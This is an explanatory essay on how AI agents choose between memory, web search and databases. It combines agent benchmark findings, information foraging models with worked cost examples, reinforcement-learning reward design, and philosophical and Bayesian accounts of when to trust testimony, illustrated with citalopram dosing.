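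A specialist tool can also give access to less of a database than its public website does. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connect agents to scientific databases. One database had search functions that the agent's version of the tool left out. Another had a filter on its website that programs could not use. In both cases, an agent could find things on the website that the tool could not return. Agents also made mistakes of their own. One read a score on a logarithmic scale as an ordinary number, which can make a huge difference look small.

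An agent can query a database correctly and then fail to use the result when it searches the web. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) tested this with 380 questions that require both a database and web search. In its example, an agent must find a company's main battery supplier in a database, then check the news for strikes at that supplier. A typical failure is to find the supplier, but then search for battery strikes in general and answer with whichever company is most prominent in the news.

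On 120 hard questions, the three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and GLM-5.2) succeeded in 25% to 28% of attempts. Their success rate was highest, at 43% to 47%, when they could query the two sources separately and compare the lists. It fell to 7% to 28% when they had to use the result from one source to guide the search in the other. Even when they could query the sources separately, agents sometimes settled on a candidate that only one source supported. Because every question required both tools, these failures don't show which tool an agent would choose freely, but they do show that a record of database calls is weak evidence that the answer came from the database.

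### What Anthropic's testers saw

The clearest report of agents favoring poor sources is *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), in which Anthropic's engineers describe a research feature. A lead agent divides a question among several others that search at the same time. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently picked content farms (sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank high in search results) over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

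The engineers added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts and say this helped. They also told the agents to look through all available tools before starting and to prefer specialized tools over generic ones. Without such guidance, an agent might search the public web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

This is useful first-hand evidence, but the account gives no figures for how often the problem occurred before or after the change. It also concerns the choice among web pages, not between the web and a database. The search engine may have caused much of the problem, because content farms are designed to rank first and an agent that opens the top results will get them even if it doesn't favor them. Since a personal blog is seldom authoritative enough to settle a question, the testers were probably judging reliability more than authority.

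Agents can also ask for better sources in their queries. *DeepStress* (2026) tested search agents with documents of varying quality and counted how often they added terms like "official" or "reliable source". Some agents did so more often when the documents were less trustworthy. The effect was small and the analysis exploratory, so this is weak evidence that agents correct for bad results without being told to.

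### Answering from memory

Memory is the easiest source to use, and researchers have tested more directly when agents rely on it and when they search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions for *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* Half asked for widely known facts, and half for details from news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training had ended. A good agent should answer the first half from memory and use search for the second.

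GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did roughly that, searching on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on just 20% of the news questions, even though it got 38 of 39 right when it did search. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information to answer". It may have detected a gap in its knowledge and still not searched, or it may just have picked that option readily. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it could not reliably detect when they had searched.

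The comparison is flawed because most of the models were instructed to search only for current or obscure information, but a programming error kept that instruction from GPT-5 mini. Grok received the instruction and still searched almost as often as GPT-5 mini, so the instruction can't explain the whole gap between Mistral and the others.

The wording of a question also affected whether models searched. Over half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the familiar questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok, and 34% and 2% for Mistral. So time cues explain some of the searching that might otherwise suggest models can detect the limits of their knowledge.

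The question "What is the maximum daily dose of citalopram?" has no such cue. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also did not test questions like this one, where the model has learned an answer that used to be right. When asked about a news item, a model may detect that it has no answer to recall, but here it may recall the old 60 mg limit.

A reasoning step can make an agent more likely to check its guesses. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a lead agent could delegate web searches to other agents. It often settled for a plausible guess from memory when it had no reasoning step, but planned a search and verified the guess when it had one.

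But the same study found cases where looking things up made the answer worse. Sometimes the model remembered the correct identifier, but a web search returned a wrong one and the agent used that one in its calculation. In other cases, a search found nothing and the agent reported insufficient information, although it could have answered correctly from memory.

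## When is the cheap source the right one to use?

Looking things up takes time and money, and in some of the cases just described it also replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An agent that took every question to the most authoritative source would waste effort on many that a quick search could settle. The cheap source is therefore sometimes the right choice, but it is hard to tell when. Information foraging theory, which began as an account of how people search, gives a way to work this out.

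Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, proposed the theory while working at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. They adapted it from optimal foraging theory, a branch of biology that uses mathematical optimization to predict how animals feed. An animal does well if it gets a lot of energy for the time it spends hunting and eating. A person looking for information does well, by analogy, if the search has a high rate of gain:

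$$R=\frac{G}{T_B+T_W}$$

G is the value of the information found, T_B is the time spent getting to sources, and T_W is the time spent using them. For an agent, T_B and T_W can measure tool calls or money instead of time.

In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) modeled information scent, the cues a searcher uses to guess what a source will yield before opening it. For web search, these are mostly titles and snippets. For a database, an agent's main cue is the tool description. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) explain in *Information Farming* that people put more effort into a source with a strong scent and may abandon one with a weak one.

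The diet model concerns which kinds of source to use at all. Suppose an agent is compiling a list of drugs that interact with citalopram. Finding a drug label takes two tool calls, reading it takes four, and a label lists 12 interactions, so labels alone give two interactions per call. The agent's searches also turn up short health articles, each of which takes one call to read and adds one interaction. The agent should skip the articles, because a call spent on labels yields twice as much. In general, a type of source is worth adding only if

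$$\frac{g_k}{h_k}>R$$

where g_k is what one item of that type yields, h_k is the cost of reading it, and R is the rate the agent already gets from better sources.

So a source isn't worth using just because it takes few calls. Whether the agent should read the articles depends on how easily it can get something better, not on how many articles there are. If finding a label took 12 calls instead of two, the agent would get 0.75 interactions per call from labels alone, and the articles would be worth reading.

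### When to move on

The patch model concerns how long an agent should stay with a source, or "patch", after reaching it. Its central result is the marginal value theorem, from a model the biologist Eric Charnov developed in 1973. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) uses it as the classic introduction to the field.

Suppose that all sources are alike and that reaching a new one costs τ. Spending t units of effort in a source yields g(t), and each further unit adds less than the one before. The overall rate of gain is then

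$$R(t)=\frac{g(t)}{\tau+t}$$

To find the best time to leave, set the derivative of this rate to zero. That gives g′(t)(τ + t) = g(t), or

$$g'(t^*)=\frac{g(t^*)}{\tau+t^*}$$

The left side is the marginal yield, or what one more unit of effort in this source would add. The right side is the average rate, including the effort of moving between sources. The agent should leave a source when its marginal yield falls to the average rate available elsewhere. If some sources are richer than others, the same rule keeps the agent in the rich ones longer, but it still leaves every source at the same marginal yield.

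For example, suppose an agent is collecting reported side effects of citalopram. Reaching a new source takes two calls, and reading each page takes one more. The first page of a source has eight side effects that the agent hasn't seen, and each later page has half as many new ones as the page before.

| Pages read | New on the last page | Total found | Calls, including the move | Found per call |
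|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 6 | 2.50 |

The agent should leave after two pages. The third page has two new side effects, but the agent averages three per call by moving on. If reaching a new source took six calls instead of two, the agent should read three pages before leaving.

An agent can easily read a source for too long by comparing the average number of findings per page so far with the rate elsewhere. After four pages, the agent here has found an average of 3.75 side effects per page, which is still more than the three per page it would find elsewhere, but the next page would add almost nothing.

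The rule also assumes that the forager knows the average rate elsewhere. An animal can learn this from experience, but an agent that starts each conversation from scratch has no record of what its tools usually yield unless a developer supplies one. Green (1989) raised a similar concern about biological models in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, arguing that one of foraging theory's two basic models was less interesting than it should be because it made no realistic assumptions about the environment or the forager's behavior.

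Web agents can use much simpler stopping rules. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of dead ends, with the address and cause of each failure, so that it doesn't return to them. Mostafa and Saha compare this to a person remembering that a page had a weak scent. Every four steps, a planning component also reviews the agent's progress and decides whether the task is done. Neither rule compares the value of the current page with what another source might offer. The system does well on a benchmark of web tasks, but the score is for the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the stopping rules help.

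An agent can also stop too early, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did in Kim and Huang's finance test when it had only web search. Each of those questions had a single right figure, like the question about the maximum dose of citalopram. The marginal value theorem is less useful for such questions because the agent needs one number, rather than a series of findings that gradually become scarcer. The choice of source then depends on how likely each one is to give the right number.

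### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose that web search gives the right dose 80% of the time and costs 1 unit, while the label database gives it 97% of the time and costs 4. (The numbers are made up, but a database lookup could well cost more, since drug labels can be very long.) Let V be the value of a correct answer in the same units, and count a wrong answer as worth nothing. On average, web search is then worth 0.80V − 1, and the database 0.97V − 4. The database is the better choice when

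$$0.97V-4>0.80V-1,\quad\text{so}\quad V>\frac{3}{0.17}\approx 17.6$$

The more expensive source is worth using when the value of a correct answer exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra accuracy. If the database cost 3 units more than web search but were only two percentage points more accurate, a correct answer would have to be worth at least 150 units to justify using the database.

A wrong dose is usually worse than no answer. If a wrong answer does harm H, the condition becomes V + H > 17.6, where V + H is the whole difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. At one cent per unit, Anthropic's price for a web search, the threshold is about 18 cents. Most people would value the difference between a right and a wrong dose for a patient at far more than that, even if the threshold were raised to account for the wait.

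Answering from memory fits the same scheme. If memory costs nothing and is right 70% of the time, it is best for answers worth less than 10 units. Web search is best between 10 and 17.6 units, and the database is best above that.

These thresholds are correct only if the agent's estimates are accurate. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) stresses that a forager acts on expected costs and values, and forages efficiently only when these match the real ones. If the agent wrongly believes that web search is right 90% of the time, the accuracy gap seems to be 7 points instead of 17, and the threshold rises to 3/0.07, or about 42.9. The agent will then search the web for answers worth between 17.6 and 42.9 units, when it should use the database.

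An agent that searches the web may therefore be making a sensible saving, misjudging the source or ignoring what is at stake:

| Case | Real value of a correct answer | Agent's error | Web search, on average | Database, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified economy | 10 | None | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Misjudged reliability | 30 | Believes web search is right 90% of the time | 23.0 | 25.1 |
| Ignored stakes | 500 | Treats the answer as worth 10 | 399.0 | 481.0 |

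In this example, ignoring the stakes causes by far the largest loss. The agent that ignores them loses 82 units, even though its beliefs about both sources are accurate. The agent with the wrong reliability estimate loses 2.1 units, because it chooses wrongly only when the two sources are nearly equal in value.

All three cases look identical in a log of tool calls, since each contains one web search. An experimenter could separate them by raising the stakes described in the prompt. An agent with accurate estimates would switch to the database at about 17.6 units, and one that overrates web search would switch at about 42.9. An agent that ignores the stakes would never switch. The test can't identify every error, though, because an agent that estimates the database's cost at 8 units instead of 4 would switch at 41.2, almost the same point as one that overrates web search.

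The agent can also use both sources, searching the web first and consulting the database if something about the result looks wrong, such as an old date. Suppose this warning sign appears with 90% of wrong web answers and 10% of right ones. The agent then consults the database for 26% of questions. If the database is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, the agent is right about 97% of the time at an average cost of 2.04 units, which matches the database's accuracy at about half the price. This strategy depends on the sign being related to accuracy. If the sign is equally common among right and wrong answers, the agent is right only 84% of the time with the same number of checks.

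### Engineers and the nearest source

Researchers studied how people choose information sources long before AI agents existed. In *Criteria for Selection of an Information Source*, a working paper on engineers' choices, Allen and Gerstberger (1967) wrote that most earlier research had assumed people choose a source for its effectiveness.

But the findings suggested that perceived accessibility most influenced how much people used a source, according to a summary of the working paper in lecture notes from the National University of Singapore (2003). Engineers considered technical quality only after finding a source that was easy to reach. The version published a year later, Gerstberger and Allen's *Criteria used by research and development engineers in the selection of an information source* (1968), became a standard reference for the claim that a source's technical quality is unrelated to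 how much people use it.

Asking a colleague down the hall takes a minute, while a technical report might take days to arrive. If the colleague is nearly as reliable, asking them is the right choice for most questions, so the finding doesn't establish that the engineers were lazy. Still, if they were weighing ease of access against accuracy, quality should have made some difference among sources that were equally easy to reach. A complete lack of relationship between quality and use suggests either that they were ignoring quality or that the sources within easy reach were all good enough.

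The lecture notes list two further conclusions that bear on agents. People with a strong motive to find something specific may seek out less accessible sources, as they should if a correct answer matters more to them. Also, the more experience people have with a source, the more accessible it seems. This can make a bad choice persist, because someone who never uses the database never discovers that it is easier to use than it looks, and so continues to need too strong a reason to try it.

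Later studies found that how strongly people favor accessible sources depends on the task. *Information channel/source selection as a correlate of technical uncertainty* (Holland, Stead and Leibrock, 1976) surveyed 384 engineers and scientists at a government research organization and found that those facing more technical uncertainty tended to choose more efficient sources. *A Source Accessibility Effect on Media Selection* (Christensen and Bailey, 1997) found in an experiment that the effect of accessibility depended on how routine the task was.

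The largest of these studies is Anderson, Glassman and colleagues' *An investigation of factors affecting how engineers and scientists seek information* (2001). They asked 872 American aerospace engineers and scientists to think of the most important project, task or problem they had worked on in the past six months. The respondents ranked five ways of getting information, ranging from their own knowledge and files to the technical literature. They also rated how much factors such as ease of use, technical quality and cost mattered when they chose among written sources.

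The results partly supported the older view. The engineers strongly preferred talking to reading, which fits the idea that people choose what takes the least effort. When they chose among written sources, however, neither accessibility nor quality significantly predicted use. Their choice depended most on how important they thought the source's information was to their work.

This is weaker evidence against Gerstberger and Allen than it seems, because Anderson and colleagues asked about each person's most important recent project, where the stakes are highest and saving a little effort should matter least. They also relied on what people remembered and reported, and few engineers would readily say that they had picked a report because it was on the nearest shelf. Together, the studies suggest that people do try to save effort, but less so when the answer matters more. An agent should do the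 same, but whether it does depends largely on its training.

### How training sets the price of a lookup

An agent doesn't pay for its own searches, so any effort it makes to limit their cost comes from its training or instructions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward, can directly teach an agent to limit costs.

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The expected reward is 0.80 − λ for web search and 0.97 − 4λ for the database, so the database earns more when λ is below 0.17/3, or about 0.057. This matches the earlier calculation, with every correct answer worth 1/λ units. The agent therefore learns to use web search when λ is 0.1, which makes each correct answer worth 10 units, and the database when λ is 0.01, which makes each worth 100.

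The same penalty applies to every question. An agent that gets the same reward for a film's release date as for a drug's maximum dose has no reason to work harder on the dose. It may learn which questions web search gets wrong, since wrong answers lower its reward, but the reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Removing the penalty avoids this problem but gives the agent reason to use the most accurate source for every question, however trivial.

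The mix of training questions also affects which source the agent learns to use. Suppose only one question in ten has the 17-point accuracy gap and both sources are equally accurate on the rest. The average gap is then 1.7 points. If the agent can't tell which questions have the gap, a penalty of 0.006 is enough to teach it to use the cheap source for every question.

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used information foraging theory to design a more elaborate reward. Their system, InForage, trains a model to search in several steps, and it scores each attempt as

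$$R=\beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\left(R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha R_{\text{gain}}\right)$$

R_outcome measures whether the final answer is right. R_gain measures how much of the evidence needed for the answer the model found, so a model that finds good evidence but answers wrongly still gets some credit. T is the number of steps, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. Every step after the second multiplies the whole reward by β, so long searches get a smaller reward.

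To compute R_gain, Qian and Liu needed questions with a record of which web pages held the evidence. Annotators started from a single claim, searched the web, and followed links between claims until they had a question that required at least four claims to answer. They wrote 500 questions by hand, and GPT-4o then generated about 20,000, mostly automatically. Qian and Liu used only pages from January to March 2025 to keep the model from answering from memory.

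They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and tested it on seven existing question sets and 500 questions of their own. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Method | Average of all eight sets | Qian and Liu's web questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.9% | 4.0% |
| One search before answering | 26.5% | 23.4% |
| Search-o1, which searches while reasoning | 26.9% | 36.7% |
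| Search-R1, trained by reinforcement learning to search | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| InForage | 41.0% | 44.1% |

InForage also had the best score on each individual set. Its lead on the web questions is partly because they came from the same process as some of its training data. But it also led on sets it hadn't trained on, such as TriviaQA, where it scored 59.7% against 55.2% for the best rival.

Qian and Liu then removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. Without the reward for finding evidence, scores fell across the question sets. Without the penalty for long searches, they fell on every set except the web questions, which needed the most steps. Qian and Liu suggest that complex tasks may require longer searches. We would expect this from weighing the benefit of a search against the resources it uses, because a penalty that suits easy questions is too high for hard ones. The scores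 measure accuracy, so they don't show how many searches the penalty saved.

The formula also has some effects that a designer might not intend. The penalty starts only after the second step, so the reward never favors answering from memory to avoid a first search. Each later step reduces the reward by the same factor, whether the agent runs a quick search or reads a long document. The penalty also limits how many extra steps the agent will take to improve its accuracy. With β = 0.9 and no evidence reward, going from 80% to 97% accuracy justifies one extra step, because the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.87 (0.9 × 0.97). If it takes two extra steps, the reward falls to 0.79, so the agent does better by stopping at 80%. The formula doesn't account for the stakes of a question, so the agent would accept the less accurate answer even for a patient's dose.

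Rewarding evidence has one advantage over rewarding only the answer. An agent that opens the escitalopram page by mistake can still give the right dose limit for a citalopram patient over 60. If only the answer counted, the agent would get the full reward. InForage would give it a smaller one, because it hadn't found the page that held the evidence. But someone has to decide in advance which pages count as evidence, and the reward doesn't train the agent to judge for itself which of two pages is more reliable.

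### Where agents differ from foragers

Foraging theory assumes that time spent in one place is time not spent elsewhere. This holds for a bird or a person reading, but less so for an agent that can call several tools at once, as GPT-5.5 did in Ye's test of changing tools. Checking the web and the label database together might take no longer than checking the database alone, but it still costs more money. The trade-off is then about money more than time, so an agent that copied human habits could end up saving time at the expense of money.

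Long documents are also expensive for agents because the whole conversation goes back to the model after each call. A 20,000-word drug label fetched at the start of a ten-step task may go through the model ten times. Providers can charge less for repeated text, but a long prompt can also distract the model. Mostafa and Saha blame growing prompts for much of the unreliability of web agents on long tasks, and they designed their system to keep only the goal, recent actions and a few facts. Returning only the dosage section of the label would be a simple way for a developer to lower the cost of the better source.

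The user may have to do the work that an agent saves by choosing an easier source. Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that generative AI is turning people from foragers, who gather information from many places, into farmers, who grow it by prompting. In this analogy, farmers also have to weed, which means finding and removing errors and invented citations. If a user spends the equivalent of 3 units checking a dose that came from web search, the agent saves nothing by avoiding the database.

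Users may also struggle to notice a poor choice of source. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour point out that people can see the alternatives on a page of search results, but a chatbot gives them one answer and no sense of what else was available. Their paper is a thought experiment with hypotheses for later testing, and it concerns chatbots more than agents with tools. But the point seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent, which may look at dozens of results and give the user only one.

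The most serious gap in the analogy is that information scent tracks relevance, and a relevant page can be wrong. The old web page that gives 60 mg and the current label are both about the maximum dose of citalopram. Suppose the web result is relevant 95% of the time and true in 84% of those cases, while the label is relevant 98% of the time and true in 99% of those. Multiplying gives the earlier figures of 80% and 97%. An agent that went by relevance alone would see a difference of only three points and wouldn't use the database until a correct answer was worth 100 units, nearly six times the proper threshold.

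An animal that follows a misleading scent soon finds out, because there is no food. An agent that follows misleading cues to an outdated dose still finds what it was looking for, a clear number from a page on the right subject. Unless it checks the date or another source, it can't tell that the search failed or learn from the mistake. To use the cost calculation, the agent needs an estimate of how often a source is right, and that estimate has to come from something other than the cues that led it to the page.

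## When is it reasonable to take a source's word?

An agent that reads "40 mg" on a web page usually has no other evidence that the figure is correct. Philosophers call such an assertion testimony, whether it comes from a witness in court, a drug label or a stranger on the street. They have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony, and their answers suggest what an agent should look for in a source besides relevance to its question.

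The main dispute is about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think a hearer can justify trust in testimony by inference from other sources, such as perception and memory. Anti-reductionists think testimony makes belief reasonable in its own right.

### Trust that a source has to earn

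David Hume gave the classic reductionist argument in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that nothing in a report guarantees that it is true, so our only reason to believe reports is that past ones have usually been right. We should therefore trust each kind of report only as far as experience supports it. Hume also listed grounds for suspicion: the witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. Most of these grounds apply to web pages with little change.

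Hume added that an unlikely claim needs stronger testimony. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never experienced anything like it. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though the reports were true. An agent whose training text mostly gave 60 mg as the limit for citalopram is in a similar position when it first reads that the limit is 40 mg. It is reasonable for the agent to have some doubt about the new figure, as long as good evidence can overcome that doubt.

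The best-known objection, from C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992), concerns Hume's phrase "our observation". If this means what one person has observed, it is far too little, since nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what they believe. If it means what people in general have observed, the argument is circular, because the hearer knows about most of it only through testimony. The problem is worse for an agent, because nearly everything it could check a report against is another report, with a few exceptions such as running a program to see whether it works.

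In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) defends a more modest kind of reductionism. She rejects the idea that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances suggest otherwise. She thinks this assumption would license gullibility. She also thinks it is unnecessary, because a hearer can independently confirm that a particular speaker is trustworthy without first proving that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer does this partly by watching the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. But people are barely better than chance at spotting lies, so watching for signs may work no better than blind trust, and a web page offers even fewer signs than a speaker's face.

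### Trust by default

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of his writings, held that nature gives people two matching tendencies: to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. Reid argued that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would grow with experience, so children would be the most skeptical and wise adults the most credulous, but the opposite is true. He also thought that most people could not find reasons for believing a thousandth of what they hear, so anyone who insisted on such reasons would know almost nothing.

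The second argument is stronger, because a natural tendency to trust doesn't show that trust is justified. The problem it raises also affects agents, which usually check a page by reading another page that they would then have to check too. But Reid's case for trust depends on people being mostly truthful. He claimed that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. That may be roughly right for conversation, but there's no reason to expect it of a content farm.

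Under Tyler Burge's version (1993), the Acceptance Principle, a person may accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to (quoted in Goldman's *Experts*, 2001). This version doesn't depend on people being truthful by nature. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) traces the principle to two default entitlements, to rely on one's own understanding of a message and to rely on the rationality of its source. Roughly, an intelligible message normally comes from a rational being, and rational beings generally aim at the truth.

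As Malmgren describes in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge also compares testimony to memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps, but remembering a step doesn't make it better supported. If testimony works the same way, a stated dose that is copied across ten websites in turn is no better supported on the tenth than on the first.

Default trust is easy to abuse when anyone can produce intelligible text with little effort. Goldman points out a different problem: the principle doesn't help when two sources conflict. A hearer may be entitled to believe each of them at first, but can't be entitled to believe both. An agent faces this problem when one source gives the maximum dose of citalopram as 40 mg and another gives it as 60 mg. It needs evidence about the sources, which can greatly change how believable their claims are. In one of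 Goldman's examples, a person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing traffic. The descriptions seem believable until the listener looks and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A date of 2010 on a page about citalopram's maximum dose is a similar reason to doubt what the page says.

### Conditions on both sides

Jennifer Lackey argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that each camp looks at only half of the exchange. On her view, the speaker's statement must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it.

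She argues against default trust with the example of a diary, written in what looks like English, that an alien appears to have dropped in a forest. The finder has no evidence against the diary, so a default rule would permit believing it. But the finder also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, whether the diary is fiction or whether the words mean what they seem to mean. An agent that connects to an unknown server and finds a tool called "lookup_drug" knows little more about the tool than the finder knows about the diary.

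A hearer's good reasons for trust aren't enough either, because a patient can have good reasons to trust a doctor who is guessing. Lackey also argued that the statement has to be reliable, but the speaker doesn't have to believe it. A teacher who privately rejects evolution can still give pupils knowledge of it by teaching the textbook accurately. This makes Lackey's account easier than most to apply to databases, which have no beliefs.

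The usual objection to requiring reasons for trust is that small children learn from their parents without having such reasons. Lackey replied that default trust has the same difficulty, since a child who can't weigh reasons for trust can't weigh reasons for doubt either.

The dispute matters most when an agent knows nothing about a source. Whether the agent should trust it by default depends on the stakes, as does the choice of where to look. Default trust may be enough for a film's release date, but not for a patient's drug dose.

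### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman asked what a novice should do when two supposed experts disagree and the novice can't settle the question alone. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people able to judge them, including formal credentials;
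4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

An agent can easily get the first kind, since arguments are text. Goldman thought novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because it rests on claims from inside the field. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. He warned against taking quick, smooth answers as a sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can have the same polish. A web page written by a language model can have it too.

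But an agent isn't a typical novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that someone deciding between experts can assess either the issue or the people. It considers assessing the issue very unpromising for a layperson, because training gives experts a large advantage. A model that can follow the statistics in a clinical trial has a better chance. However, its knowledge may be out of date, and it would then judge the current label by the old limit.

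Agreement is easy to find because one search returns many pages, but the agent often can't tell whether their conclusions are independent. It can judge credentials from web addresses, authors' names and journal titles. Some of these are hard to fake, such as an address on the FDA's own site, but anyone can put "medically reviewed" at the top of a page. The agent can sometimes see a source's interests, for instance when a page that praises a drug also sells it. Track records are the hardest for an agent to get, since it normally encounters each source as if for the first time in every conversation.

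### How much one report should count

Goldman worked out the value of agreement with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

H is a claim, and E is the evidence, here a report that H is true. The odds of H are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this report if H is true divided by the chance of getting it if H is false.

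Suppose an agent remembers the old 60 mg limit and assigns a 20% probability to the limit being 40 mg, then finds a page that gives 40 mg. If the chance of finding such a report was 90% if the limit is 40 mg and 10% if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. A second, independent page with the same ratio raises the odds to 81:4, or 95%.

The ratio depends on how a source goes wrong as well as how often. Suppose a page that is right 90% of the time gives 60 mg. If wrong pages always give 60 mg when the true limit is 40 mg, the ratio in favor of 60 mg is 0.90/0.10, or 9. If wrong pages were spread evenly over five different numbers, including 60 mg, it would be 0.90/0.02, or 45. Agreement on a number is therefore much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong than when all the pages could have made the same mistake, as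 any page from before August 2011 could have done here.

Bayes' rule also shows how much a source's interests can matter. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with company sponsors. Suppose both groups studied similar drugs and half of the drugs deserved an unfavorable report. Then even if no good drug got an unfavorable company-sponsored report, at least 90% of the company-sponsored reports on bad drugs weren't unfavorable. The likelihood ratio of a company-sponsored report that isn't unfavorable is therefore at most 1/0.90, or about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence that the drug is good. For nonprofit-sponsored reports, the limit is 1/0.24, or about 4.2.

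### When a second source adds nothing

The jump from 69% to 95% depends on the second page being independent of the first. Let X and Y stand for two sources each asserting H. The likelihood ratio for both reports together is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the agent stays at 69%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet their agreement adds no evidence. He shows the same for a less devoted follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the follower is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. He calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

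Many pages fall between a pure copy and an independent source. Suppose the second page has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first and otherwise reports a separate check of the dose, with the same 90% and 10% chances as before. The second fraction is then 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7.

| Second page | Likelihood ratio it adds | Probability that the limit is 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% |
| Copies the first | 1 | 69% |
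| Copies half the time | 1.7 | 80% |
| Independent | 9 | 95% |

A second page loses most of its value as evidence if half the time it just copies the first. A few independent sources can therefore outweigh many that copy. Five pages that copied 60 mg from the same article count as one report, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Two independent pages that give 40 mg have a combined ratio of 81. If those are the only two possible limits, the seven pages together favor 40 mg by 9 to 1.

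David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can add evidence if the copier is selective. If a pharmacist runs a website that reproduces drug labels only after comparing each one with the approved version, finding a label there is a further reason to believe it, even though it is a copy. Goldman's formula allows for this, because the pharmacist is more likely to reproduce a correct label than a wrong one. Goldman also describes someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees. The agent needs to know whether the second source would have caught an error in the first. Identical wording or a link to the same article suggests that it would not.

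### Learning how reliable a source is

These calculations need an estimate of how often a source is right, which an agent can get from the source's track record. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't answer questions in a field seems unable to check anyone else's answers.

His solution relies on questions that become easy to answer later. Today only an expert can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. A novice can then trust a person who has often been right on questions that were hard when that person answered them. The novice can also trust people whom proven experts have trained or vouched for.

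A standard way to turn a track record into an estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

where s is the number of correct claims among the n that someone has checked. The numbers a and b describe the starting expectation, as if the source already had a right answers and b wrong ones on its record. With a and b both equal to 1, an untested source has an estimated reliability of 50%. After 9 correct answers out of 10, the estimate is 10/12, or 83%. After 90 out of 100, it is 91/102, or 89%. The success rate is the same, but the longer record justifies more trust.

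A short record also makes each new report count for less. If a source is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no, a reliability of 83% means a likelihood ratio of 5. One report then raises the agent's confidence in the reported answer from 20% to 56%. A source known to be right 90% of the time would raise it to 69%.

The starting numbers are where Hume and Reid part company. Taking Reid's remark about liars literally, an agent could begin with a = 100 and b = 1, which is a reliability of 99%. If the source then gets half of its answers wrong, the two starting points give these estimates:

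| Answers checked | Wrong answers | Cautious start (1 and 1) | Trusting start (100 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 54% |

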